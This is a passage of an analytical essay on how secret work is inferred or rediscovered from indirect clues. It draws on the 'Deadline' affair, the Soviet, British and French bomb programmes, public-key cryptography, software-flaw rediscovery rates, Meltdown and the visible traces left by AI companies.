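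The New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017) reconstructs the investigation that followed. On 8 March an officer of the Counter-Intelligence Corps visited the editor, John W. Campbell, who lectured the officer on the long public history of atomic energy. Other agents recorded the return addresses on Cartmill's mail and had his postman question him about the story. Cartmill boasted that nobody had given him any scientific facts, but when an agent confronted him in May, he handed over Campbell's letters, from which he had copied much of the science almost word for word.

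Campbell had told Cartmill in August 1943 that it was "fact, not theory" that researchers had separated uranium-235 and had pounds of it. He was wrong, because the big American separation plants hadn't yet started up. Had he been right, the investigators would have had good reason to worry. Wellerstein found that the story got the basic idea right, as many others had, but got few of the specifics right. The investigators also interviewed an engineer and a writer who had recently had lunch with Campbell. Both said that everything in the story came from public sources, though the engineer called it "childish" and the writer thought it quite accurate.

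A security officer at Oak Ridge, where the project was enriching uranium, accepted that the information might be public but objected to having it all in one convenient place. The concern was reasonable, and Bostrom called this kind of risk an attention hazard. There is no sign, though, that any foreign scientist learned anything from "Deadline".

Campbell had been making similar guesses for years. In July 1941 he published a magazine article on whether the United States was developing a radioactive dust as a weapon. He named Harold Urey and Ernest Lawrence as scientists working on atomic energy, and Vannevar Bush's National Defense Research Committee as their sponsor. All of this was right, but Wellerstein considers it a good guess and not a leak. Urey had won a Nobel Prize for separating forms of hydrogen, Lawrence had won one for his atom-smashers, and Bush ran defence research in general,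 so anyone who knew which skills the work needed could have named them.

The method also produced mistakes. Campbell placed the Danish physicist Niels Bohr at Princeton when Bohr was still in occupied Denmark, and he expected poisonous dust instead of an explosion. His letters also mention spending half a day talking to nuclear researchers at Columbia University in 1940, so he wasn't relying only on published information.

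Albert Leffingwell's 1944 detective novel, *The Last Secret*, came closer to Flerov's reasoning. Leffingwell had evidently read a 1941 *New York Times* report in which the president of a science writers' association complained that the government was suppressing news about uranium-235. In the novel, a physicist cites such a complaint as a sign of secret work, and adds that 35 cyclotrons are running overtime and 1,600 or 1,700 physicists are at work. Leffingwell had correctly inferred a large government effort from silence and staffing, but the secret weapon in his plot is a German ray. An official at the Office of Censorship called the book "a load of poppycock".

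The best-known story about Campbell is that he deduced the existence of the project from his subscription records, because so many readers had changed their address to Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico. In an online discussion, *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers*, a researcher writing about the "Deadline" affair looked for a source and found none. Some versions of the story name Oak Ridge or Hanford instead, and others add a map with pins. One participant recalled a lecture in which the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov spoke of newsstand orders, not subscribers, and said Oak Ridge had overtaken New York and Boston during the war. Campbell didn't mention the clue when the *New Yorker* interviewed him about atomic bombs in August 1945, though by then he had little reason to keep it quiet.

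Los Alamos was also not a postal address. Linn's Stamp News describes a March 1945 letter to a soldier there, correctly addressed to Box 1663, the laboratory's cover address. That rules out the usual version of the story but not the underlying idea, since a clerk could also have noticed a surprising number of physicists sharing one box in Santa Fe.

On 13 March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* published an article, reprinted on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, by a columnist who had just been on holiday in New Mexico. He reported a closed city of 5,000 to 6,000 people, with its own power plant and a director whom the headline called a "2nd Einstein". A holidaymaker could therefore learn the project's location, its approximate size and the kind of person in charge, but these facts would not have told a foreign government how to make a bomb.

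Campbell understood that his own silence could be a clue. According to Scientifictionist (1946), a magazine for science-fiction fans, he persuaded the army that suppressing atomic stories in *Astounding* would tip off the enemy. The New York Review of Science Fiction says instead that he received a stern letter telling him to comply with the censorship rules, and that stories of atomic war disappeared from the magazine for the next year. Campbell's version makes him look better, but his argument was sound, because readers who had followed such stories for years might have noticed their absence.

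### What AI companies leave in view

AI companies now leave the same kinds of traces, some of them easy to see but hard to interpret. In 2024 Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion within three months of its launch, without a product. Competitors could infer that investors trusted Sutskever, but not whether he had shown them a promising result. Funding is also weaker evidence in a boom, as the earlier calculation about hype showed.

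Hiring can reveal more about what a laboratory plans to work on. One that suddenly hires chip designers or roboticists is probably planning to build chips or robots, much as Campbell guessed that a uranium project would need Urey. But a company that hires from a competitor gains the person's skill as well as a clue to the competitor's plans, so its later success is poor evidence that it inferred anything.

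Data centres are much harder to hide. The research institute Epoch AI uses satellite images and public documents such as building permits to estimate their power capacity, and then how much computing they can support. Like the NSA's budget, these estimates help outsiders judge what a company has the resources to do. But a photograph of a cooling system can't show whether the machines are training a new model or answering customers' questions, let alone what training method they use.

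Companies have also published less. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 in 2023 left out the model's size and how the company had trained it, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Flerov's reasoning may not apply here, because it depended on a sharp change in what scientists published on one subject.

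A company that keeps nearly everything secret gives less away by keeping quiet about any particular subject. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain approach works. If a company stops publishing on 90 per cent of approaches that work and only 10 per cent of those that don't, the method used earlier gives a new estimate of 50 per cent when the company goes quiet. If it stops publishing on 80 per cent of those that don't work, the estimate rises only to 11 per cent. A team that usually publishes its work may still attract attention if it stops publishing on one topic.

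Nobody seems to have systematically recorded how often such signs have correctly predicted an AI company's unpublished work. The famous historical cases can't be used to calculate a success rate, because people mostly remember the correct guesses. To measure it, researchers would have to record predictions based on hiring, construction and publication records before companies announced their results, then count both false alarms and successes. Estimates of computing capacity would be the easiest to check, since companies sometimes disclose the true figures later. A prediction about a method could remain untested for years if the company never published the method.

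## Nuclear weapons programmes

Nuclear weapons programmes are a better test than AI companies, because governments couldn't hide their first explosions for long and many of the records are now open. Wiener expected other countries to need only a few years to build a bomb once they knew it was possible, while Spedding thought the real secret was know-how. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima, which either man could have cited as support.

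### Szilard's campaign for silence

In 1933, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more than one other. He saw that it might lead to a weapon, told few people, and transferred his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), only one other person, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, had the same idea before 1939.

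The idea of a nuclear chain reaction became much more obvious after the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938 and published his result. Szilard guessed that Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie would think of it and wanted to ask them to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of it independently within about a week.

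Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published papers in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April 1939. The second paper reported measurements showing that a chain reaction was possible. On 29 April the *New York Times* discussed the prospect of huge fission explosions, and on the same day German officials held a secret meeting on fission, which led immediately to a secret project. The papers may well have prompted the meeting. But three people had thought of a chain reaction in one week, so German physicists would probably have thought of it soon anyway.

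Fermi and Joliot-Curie had an obvious interest in publishing their own discoveries. Niels Bohr objected to secrecy on principle, because he believed science should be open and stand above national disputes.

Szilard had more success in the United States. He persuaded Fermi to withhold his work on graphite as a reactor material, and another physicist, Turner, to withhold the idea of a plutonium bomb. Other American physicists gradually joined this voluntary censorship, which produced the silence that Flerov noticed. The government later imposed secrecy systematically.

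The censorship had mixed results. American physicists worked out in May 1940 that plutonium should be suitable for a bomb. German physicists reached the same conclusion in July, and British ones in early 1941, but the Soviets learned of it only from their spies, in 1943.

Graphite looks like a clearer success for Szilard. German scientists measured its properties incorrectly, ruled it out and never discovered their mistake. Fermi's paper might have corrected them. However, Soviet physicists published the correct result in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently didn't notice. The Soviets likewise overlooked an American paper that would have helped them towards plutonium until three years later, when their spies gave them a reason to look for it. These cases support Bostrom's point about attention, since even published results were of little use to people who didn't know their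 importance.

### Five programmes, one body of physics

Ord compared the wartime programmes of the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan. All five drew on the same published physics but reached different conclusions about whether they could build a bomb in time to affect the war.

Much of the uncertainty was about the scale of the work. In 1939 one of Joliot-Curie's associates published an estimate that a bomb would need many tons of uranium-235, which is extremely hard to separate. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, secretly estimated that it would need pounds rather than tons. Their memorandum led the government to set up the MAUD committee, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

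The MAUD report correctly concluded that a bomb was feasible, but it put the cost of a production plant at $20 million. The American plants for uranium-235 eventually cost more than 40 times as much. A more accurate estimate might have discouraged the governments that read the report.

The British sent their report to the United States, where the head of the uranium committee, Lyman Briggs, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results. Both men then pressed for a larger effort. The United States spent about $15 million in the three years to late 1942 and $1.8 billion in the next three, and employed about 125,000 people at the peak.

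The other countries committed far less. Japan had about 100 researchers, and the Soviet project of 1943 had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of his article with Spinardi, says that the German and Soviet governments weren't convinced until 1945 that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale.

The American government also misjudged its main rival. Dennis notes that President Roosevelt gave the atomic bomb programme his initial approval in October 1941, at about the time Germany decided against a comparable one. The Americans went on believing that they were in a race with Germany, and this mistaken belief gave the largest secret research project of the war part of its urgency.

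The Allies learned more about the German view after the war by secretly recording a group of captured scientists. Science News' *How understanding nature made the atomic bomb inevitable* (2020) says these scientists had not thought a bomb was practical. After hearing about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, who had led the German project, quickly worked out how the Americans could have built one.

This is unusually direct support for Wiener, because Heisenberg heard the news as a prisoner with no laboratory. But he had already worked on the subject for years and only had to produce an explanation, so his case can't show how much time the same news would have saved a country that had to build factories.

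### The Soviet test of 1949

American officials didn't expect the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb as soon as it did. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) reports that in April 1947 both General Groves and Oppenheimer thought a Soviet bomb was ten years away. Naval Intelligence put the earliest date at 1952. Soviet scientists and engineers had help from a large spy network, the official American account of the bomb project, and the bombing of Hiroshima, which had shown that such a weapon worked.

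The bombing of Hiroshima had its clearest effect on the Soviet government. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, Stalin signed an order giving the atomic bomb top priority. Soviet spies had obtained a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941 and reported on plutonium in March 1943, but the programme had remained small, so Soviet scientists had part of the method for more than two years before they had the resources to use it.

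Ord explains the delay by comparing the decision to an auction in which even the losing bidders pay. A government might spend heavily and get nothing if the task turned out to need ten times as much. Proof that someone had succeeded removed much of that risk.

Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb could work, but it also gave Stalin a stronger motive to build one, because his wartime ally now had a weapon that he didn't. Germany's surrender in May had freed people and money. Nobody seems to have estimated how many years the proof alone saved, and its effect seems hard to separate from those of the other changes.

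The United States released its official account of the Manhattan Project, the Smyth report, on 12 August 1945. General Groves commissioned it partly to draw a clear line between what the project's scientists could discuss and what they had to keep secret. Ord thinks it was of relatively little use to the Soviets, who had already learned much of its content from spies, though it helped confirm that the spies' reports were reliable.

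The report's first edition accidentally included a sentence about a problem with reactors. Officials removed it from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two sentence by sentence and realised from the deletion that the problem was important.

MacKenzie gives the report more credit. It disclosed that the Americans had produced both plutonium and uranium-235, so the Soviets could concentrate on plutonium first without worrying that it wouldn't work. The Americans lacked this assurance and had paid for both routes at once, with uranium-235 costing about three times as much as plutonium. The report also served as a textbook for the thousands of engineers and workers who joined the Soviet project.

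Historians have estimated only how much time the Soviets saved by spying. Ord says these estimates commonly range from one to two years, and Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, give the same range for the information from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos. The historian Richard Rhodes estimated that espionage saved two years, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945.

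The United States published the Smyth report in August 1945, so Rhodes's estimate depends on what the Americans published as well as what the spies stole. The report would have been much more useful without the spying, and the stolen information would also have been more useful if the United States had published nothing, so the savings from the two sources can't simply be added together.

The Soviet physicists thought the spies were getting too much credit for the bomb. In *The Khariton version*, Yuli Khariton, who directed the bomb's design, and Smirnov rejected the claim that Soviet intelligence, rather than Soviet physicists, had been responsible for it. Khariton admitted that the first Soviet bomb was a copy of an American one, but in a passage that MacKenzie quotes, he said the material from Fuchs hadn't substantially reduced the amount of experimental work.

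Khariton and the intelligence officers he was answering all had reputations to protect, but the dates partly support his account. Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the American bomb in October 1945, and the Soviet test came almost four years later. Khariton had asked for 70 people for his design centre and eventually needed many times that number. A proven design made failure less likely, but Soviet engineers still had to create a new industry and learn to make every part.

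The Soviet programme also had to find enough uranium. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, said that uranium captured in Germany brought forward the start of the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year, which is as much as the lower estimate of the time saved by all the spying. If a shortage of material was holding up the programme, getting a design earlier would not have brought the test forward by the same amount.

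Ord uses the case of the Soviet spies to suggest that an AI project with security as good as Los Alamos's might still leak its key ideas within two months to two years, leaving it almost no lead to use for safety work. The Soviet case only partly supports this, because the ideas did leak at about that speed but the American lead still lasted four years. A similar leak would hurt an AI company more if its competitors already had the computers and staff to use what they learned.

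### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is a useful second test because the Soviet Union by then had an atomic industry and experienced designers, so it should have been able to act on a clue much faster than in 1945.

Each side first increased its efforts partly because of what it believed about the other. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Fuchs sent Moscow such an elaborate report in 1948 that Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive American programme. They set up a second team of theorists, which included Andrei Sakharov. The United States didn't begin an all-out programme until March 1950. According to Hirsch and Mathews, the discovery of Fuchs's spying influenced the decision to start it, because Americans feared that he had given the Soviets a head start.

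Much of what Fuchs had given the Soviets about the hydrogen bomb was misleading. By the end of 1950, American calculations had shown that the design Los Alamos had been considering since the war would not work. A Soviet team continued to study its own version until about the beginning of 1954. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a very different approach in early 1951, and the United States tested it on 1 November 1952.

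In August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a more limited weapon based on its own scientists' ideas. It tested its first hydrogen bomb in the megaton range, equivalent to millions of tons of TNT, in November 1955 (Wellerstein, 2014, *Sakharov's turning point*). Historians disagree about the origin of the insight behind this bomb, which Sakharov called the "Third Idea".

Hirsch and Mathews argued that the Soviets could have got the central idea of the hydrogen bomb from the American test of 1952. The explosion scattered radioactive debris around the world, and a skilled laboratory could have analysed the debris to work out the idea. They relied mainly on Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war. Bethe thought that the American discovery had depended on a series of accidents, and wrote in 1952 that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviets had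 followed a similar course.

Bethe also thought three years was a reasonable time for the Soviets to study the debris and build a bomb. Before the test, the science adviser Vannevar Bush urged the government to postpone it, and he and Oppenheimer both expected the Soviets to learn from it. But Bethe said he couldn't prove that the Soviets had done so, and Hirsch and Mathews accepted that they didn't know. Their evidence shows that the Soviets had an opportunity to learn the idea from the debris.

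A Soviet physics journal published a translation of their article in May 1991, hoping to provoke a response from the weapons designers. Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov replied five years later in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996), after the authorities had relaxed some secrecy rules. Khariton maintained that the hydrogen bomb was a Soviet invention. His claim is more believable because he admitted that the first Soviet atomic bomb was a copy, although he was again defending his own laboratory.

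A secret Soviet document also counts against the theory that Soviet scientists learned the central idea of the American hydrogen bomb from test debris. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955) describes a study from March to June 1954 as the first comprehensive one of its kind in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists had collected some material from the November 1952 test, but not until March 1953. If that material had revealed the central idea, it is hard to explain why both Soviet teams kept working on their older designs for the rest of 1953.

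The 1954 study is harder to rule out because it took place in the same months that the Third Idea emerged. But a document dated 14 January 1954 shows that Sakharov and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich had already abandoned both older designs for another approach. The study may have encouraged them, but it can't have caused that change.

*The Riddle of the Third Idea*, whose author is a historian of science, compares three other explanations:

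- **An old clue:** German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons scientist who became a historian, thought that the 1948 report from Fuchs contained the essential hint and that somebody remembered it six years later.
- **Another spy:** Thomas Reed, a former American weapons designer, argued that an agent passed on the secret in 1954.
- **Independent rediscovery:** The historian himself believes that Sakharov worked it out, and that Zeldovich then recognised it as something he had failed to appreciate in the report.

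No publicly available documents from the crucial months settle whether a spy helped the Soviets develop the H-bomb. Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009) says that historians found the case for a spy, made in a new book called *The Nuclear Express*, sketchy but worth investigating. Lev Feoktistov, who worked with Zeldovich, suspected outside help because the idea came so suddenly. He recalled no drawings or accurate data from abroad, but thought a few words would have been enough for people as able as Sakharov and Zeldovich.

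Goncharov also gave some weight to a feasibility signal. He suggested that the Soviets went back to the old clue when they realised that the Castle Bravo bomb of March 1954 was about 40 times as powerful as their own 1953 test. They would have inferred from this that a much better method existed. However, there is no evidence that anyone in the Soviet programme made the comparison at the time.

The main obstacle to building a hydrogen bomb seems to have been finding the Teller–Ulam idea. The United States arrived at it a little under six years after its first atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union did so in the spring of 1954, a little under five years after its own. Each then took about 20 months to test a bomb based on the idea. If the Soviets had help, it saved them surprisingly little time.

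### Britain and France

Britain should have found it easier to build an atomic bomb than the Soviet Union did, because more than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The United States ended the collaboration in 1946, but the British team wrote a manual from memory and hoped to avoid repeating most of the American work. MacKenzie's history shows that they fell far short of this hope. The first plans, in 1944, called for a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, including those working on reactors. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon itself.

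Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, after five years' work. Its scientists knew what the finished bomb should be like, but often didn't know how to make the parts. They had left detailed experimental results behind in America and had to repeat the experiments. They set out to copy the American bomb but changed it, partly because they worried about accidents. Britain also had less money than the United States, and other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled workers.

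Britain's hydrogen bomb is better evidence than the Soviet Union's that a rival can learn about the design from test debris. Bethe said that British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, which the Americans had given them. Hirsch and Mathews report Bethe's view that the British needed about three years after studying the debris, but Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, only about two years after the Soviet test. The account also depends on Bethe's memory of a conversation. If he was right, debris can reveal part of a method as well as the fact of success.

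France learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible, but many people there still thought only a superpower could build one. The British test weakened that belief, and in 1954 the French government committed to a programme. What rivals learn from a success therefore depends on who succeeded as well as on what they did. MacKenzie says China's 1964 test had a similar effect on developing countries, which had thought only highly industrialised nations could build the bomb.

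France tested an atomic bomb in 1960 but didn't test a hydrogen bomb until 1968, well over a decade after it learned that other countries had succeeded. Bethe thought that the French had been less successful at collecting debris from other countries' tests, and the United States didn't give them any. China tested its first atomic bomb four years after France but tested a hydrogen bomb a year before France did, which Bethe called a puzzle he couldn't solve. Both countries knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, so something else must explain the difference.

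### Tacit knowledge and the timelines

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that bomb-making depends on tacit knowledge. Their evidence comes from the history of Los Alamos, interviews with nearly 50 current and former staff of weapons laboratories, and the experience of later programmes.

The physicists at Los Alamos greatly underestimated the practical work. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of design. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said even the best computer models couldn't replace judgment gained from years of work and testing. Some of them were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress experience, but colleagues who favoured a ban didn't deny that experience was important.

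The dates of the later programmes are more objective. The table takes them from *Knowing Machines*, except that it counts the 1955 test as the first full Soviet hydrogen bomb.

| Country | Start of main programme | First atomic test | Years taken | First hydrogen bomb test | Further years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1955 | 6 |
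| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 1967 | 3 |

Every later atomic programme took longer than the American one, even though each began with proof that a bomb was possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect this from their argument, but the comparison depends partly on the starting dates. The American figure leaves out three years of slow work before 1942. Ord counts six and a half years from the discovery of fission to the American bomb, which is longer than the Soviet, British or French figure. But the Soviet Union had also done some research before 1945, so an earlier starting date would lengthen its total.

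Differences in resources also make the programmes hard to compare. The United States had a much larger economy than any country that built nuclear weapons later, and it spent heavily to finish before the war ended. MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledged that the dates combine the time needed to design a weapon with the time needed to produce its material. A country might have mastered the design quickly and then waited years for its factories to produce the material.

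They also noted evidence that doesn't fit a strong version of their argument. The first tests by new nuclear countries all seem to have succeeded, whereas the first two tests by Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, failed even though it had access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos. Livermore's failures look like good evidence that tacit knowledge matters, but the laboratory had deliberately tried something new, while the Soviet and British teams had stayed much closer to a proven design.

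Pakistan's programme is a closer test of how much a written design helps. American officials said that China gave Pakistan the design of a bomb that had already worked, but Pakistan still took several years to master part of the technology. One official reportedly said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try." Both statements come from officials describing a secret programme, so they are weaker evidence than the British records.

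MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that tacit knowledge probably mattered less for the hydrogen bomb than for the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union, Britain and China all moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had. They already had trained designers and working factories, and they needed a new idea more than new skills.

MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that it helps to know a task is possible. They compared this to a child seeing an older brother or sister ride a bicycle. The child still has to learn to balance, but is less likely to conclude after a few falls that it can't be done. They expected people to keep believing that the bomb was feasible, which would make its reinvention more likely even if the skills died out.

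## Codes and software flaws

Inventing a code or finding a software flaw takes much less equipment than building a nuclear weapon. A mathematician can invent a cipher on paper and a hacker can test an attack on a laptop, so the time until somebody else succeeds depends more directly on what people know and how hard they look. It is hard to tell how much a hint helped countries that wanted a nuclear weapon, because they also needed uranium and factories.

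### Three secrets in cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that this wasn't necessary. In the method now called public-key encryption, the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps another that unlocks it. Ellis showed that such a system could exist but didn't know how to build one. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a way in November 1973, using the fact that it is easy to multiply two large prime numbers but very hard to recover them from the product. Two months later Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, devised what is now called Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which the NSA may since have learned to break.

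GCHQ revealed none of this until December 1997, and by then outsiders had rediscovered all of it. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, thought of a partial solution in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, together with the key exchange now named after them. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same system as Cocks in April 1977.

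There is no sign that any of these people got a hint from GCHQ. The closest thing to one came in 1974, when Diffie visited an IBM laboratory. A researcher there couldn't discuss his own work but suggested that Diffie look up Hellman, who was interested in the same problems. The introduction was valuable, but Diffie learned nothing from it about public keys.

The history does offer some evidence about direction signals, because both groups had the general idea before they had a working system. GCHQ took nearly four years to get from Ellis's idea to Cocks's system. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman took about five months after Diffie and Hellman published their paper, although they discarded dozens of failed schemes. The published problem may have reached the right person sooner because a journal has far more readers than a secret report. Cocks had been at GCHQ for a couple of months when a colleague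 described Ellis's idea to him, and he later said that he solved the problem in about half an hour.

Differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, stayed secret for much longer. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for patterns in how the encrypted versions differ, which can reveal the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented the method in 1990. They found that the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had designed with advice from the NSA, resisted the attack surprisingly well. Small changes to the cipher's tables of numbers made it much weaker.

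Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, confirmed in a 1994 paper, *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, that the designers had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. They kept their reasons secret after talking to the NSA, because an explanation of the tables would have revealed the attack.

Outsiders had been able to see the tables since 1975, and knew that IBM and the NSA wouldn't explain them. This suggested that the designers knew something, so people studied the tables closely. The designers had been protecting the cipher from an attack that nobody outside knew about, but many outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables.

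The NSA gave a more precise hint when it corrected the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), which it had designed. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and it is secure only if nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint. The US government published SHA in 1993, announced a year later that it had a flaw, and issued a corrected version in 1995. The correction added one small operation to one step, and the NSA didn't say what the operation was for.

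In 1998, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux found a likely reason for the correction. Their attack could find two files with the same fingerprint in the original SHA with about 2^61 calculations, about 500,000 times fewer than the 2^80 that a secure function of that length should require. The attack didn't work on the corrected version. The NSA never confirmed that it had the same attack in mind, but the close match makes this the obvious explanation.

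| Secret | Known in secret by | Visible hint | Found in the open | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | None known | 1974–76 | 4 to 6 years |
| Cocks's system | 1973 | None known | 1977 | 3.4 years |
| Williamson's key exchange | 1974 | None known | 1976 | 2 to 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | Unexplained tables, 1975 | 1990 | 16 years |
| Flaw in the original SHA | 1994 or earlier | Unexplained correction, 1994–95 | 1998 | At least 4 years |

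The table doesn't show that visible hints shortened these lags. The secret with the longest lag had a hint that anyone could study, and the one with the shortest had no known hint. But three cases are too few to settle the question, and they differ in too many other ways. Very few people outside government worked on ciphers in 1975, but by 1998 there was a large academic field with its own conferences. Chabaud and Joux could also draw on differential methods like those Biham and Shamir had published.

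The precision of the hint probably mattered too. Anyone could compare the two versions of SHA and see exactly which step had worried the NSA, much as Soviet readers learned from the sentence missing from the second edition of the Smyth report. The DES tables had no earlier version for comparison. Even so, nobody explained the change to SHA, which affected only one step, until about three years after the corrected version was published.

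The cases are also a biased sample, because we know about them only through later disclosure or rediscovery. If an agency found something in 1974 that it has never disclosed and no outsider has rediscovered, the lag is already more than 50 years, but the case can't appear in any table.

### How often people find the same flaw

Software flaws allow larger samples. Someone who finds a security flaw can report it to the software's maker or keep it to use or sell. A government that keeps one for spying wants to know how soon somebody else will find it, because its own citizens are exposed to the same flaw. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure this and reached quite different figures.

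In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) that a private group of researchers had built between 2002 and 2016 and kept secret. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the underlying flaws within a year, and less than 1 per cent within 90 days. The flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years before anyone made them public.

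In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 recorded flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption software OpenSSL. They estimated that a second person found 15 to 20 per cent of flaws within a year. For Android, the figure reached about 20 per cent within 90 days.

The studies counted different things. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if somebody made it public, so they missed any that criminals or governments kept secret. The flaws they studied were also probably harder to find than most, because skilled researchers had selected them to be useful for a long time. Many people search for flaws in the software covered by *Taking Stock*, some of them hoping for a cash reward, and many use the same tools. But Herr, Schneier and Morris will also have missed some rediscoveries,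 because people stop reporting a flaw after the software's maker has fixed it.

Both figures are above the rate of about 2.5 per cent for ordinary scientific research, as one would expect if popular software resembles a crowded scientific problem. A spy agency should expect a rate nearer the lower figure when it uses a rare flaw in an obscure program, and nearer the higher figure when it uses a flaw in a popular browser.

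These rates are almost certainly out of date, because AI models now do much of the searching. Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for 2026, but some projects now receive far more reports. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Willison (2026) relays figures from the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program. The project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month this summer, about 240 times the earlier rate. The maintainer said about three-quarters of the new reports contained something worth looking at.

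More searching should produce more duplicate discoveries. If ten times as many people and machines looked for flaws, each with the same chance of success as before, Ablon and Bogart's rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent a year would rise to 44 per cent. The real figure could be higher if everybody's AI models tend to find the same flaws, or lower if the models mostly find flaws that nobody would have found before.

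Public records don't yet allow a better estimate. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team for PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, published 15 flaws between July and late October. The team also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, impossible to reproduce or duplicates. The Foundation doesn't give a separate count of the duplicates, which would have been very useful here.

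### Meltdown and the public Linux code

When researchers report a serious flaw, they usually agree on an embargo, a period in which everyone who knows about it keeps quiet while the makers prepare a fix. Embargoes are difficult for open-source software because its developers normally discuss every change in public. The fix can reveal the flaw before most users have installed it.

Meltdown, a flaw in most Intel processors, let an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system. Jann Horn of Google reported it to Intel in June 2017, and the companies planned to announce it on 9 January 2018. Operating systems, including Linux, had to change to protect their users.

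Linux developers worked on the fix for Meltdown in public during the last two months of 2017, without mentioning the flaw. They had a plausible explanation, since researchers at Graz University of Technology had published a similar change earlier that year to protect against a less serious problem. But the developers' behavior didn't fit that explanation. The new code altered one of the most delicate parts of Linux and made many programs slower, yet senior developers accepted it within weeks and also added it to older versions. LWN, a Linux news site, remarked on 20 December that the work looked like a security fix with a deadline.

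An engineer at AMD, Intel's main competitor, then supplied a direction signal. He asked the Linux developers to leave the protection switched off for AMD's processors, and his brief explanation described something those processors didn't do, from which readers could infer that Intel's did. An anonymous blogger put the clues together on 1 January, and the technology site The Register reported a major flaw in Intel's chips the next day.

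On 3 January Erik Bosman, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, announced that he had reproduced the attack. Google and the other companies published the details later that day, six days ahead of schedule.

This is a much better example of a useful hint than any of the three from cryptography. Outsiders went from a suspicion to a working attack in about two weeks, and nobody in the secret group had given them the method. But Bosman belonged to a group that had already published attacks on the same part of a processor, so he needed much less help than most people would have. Besides signaling that an attack was feasible, the fix showed what the developers were trying to protect, which is a large part of the answer.

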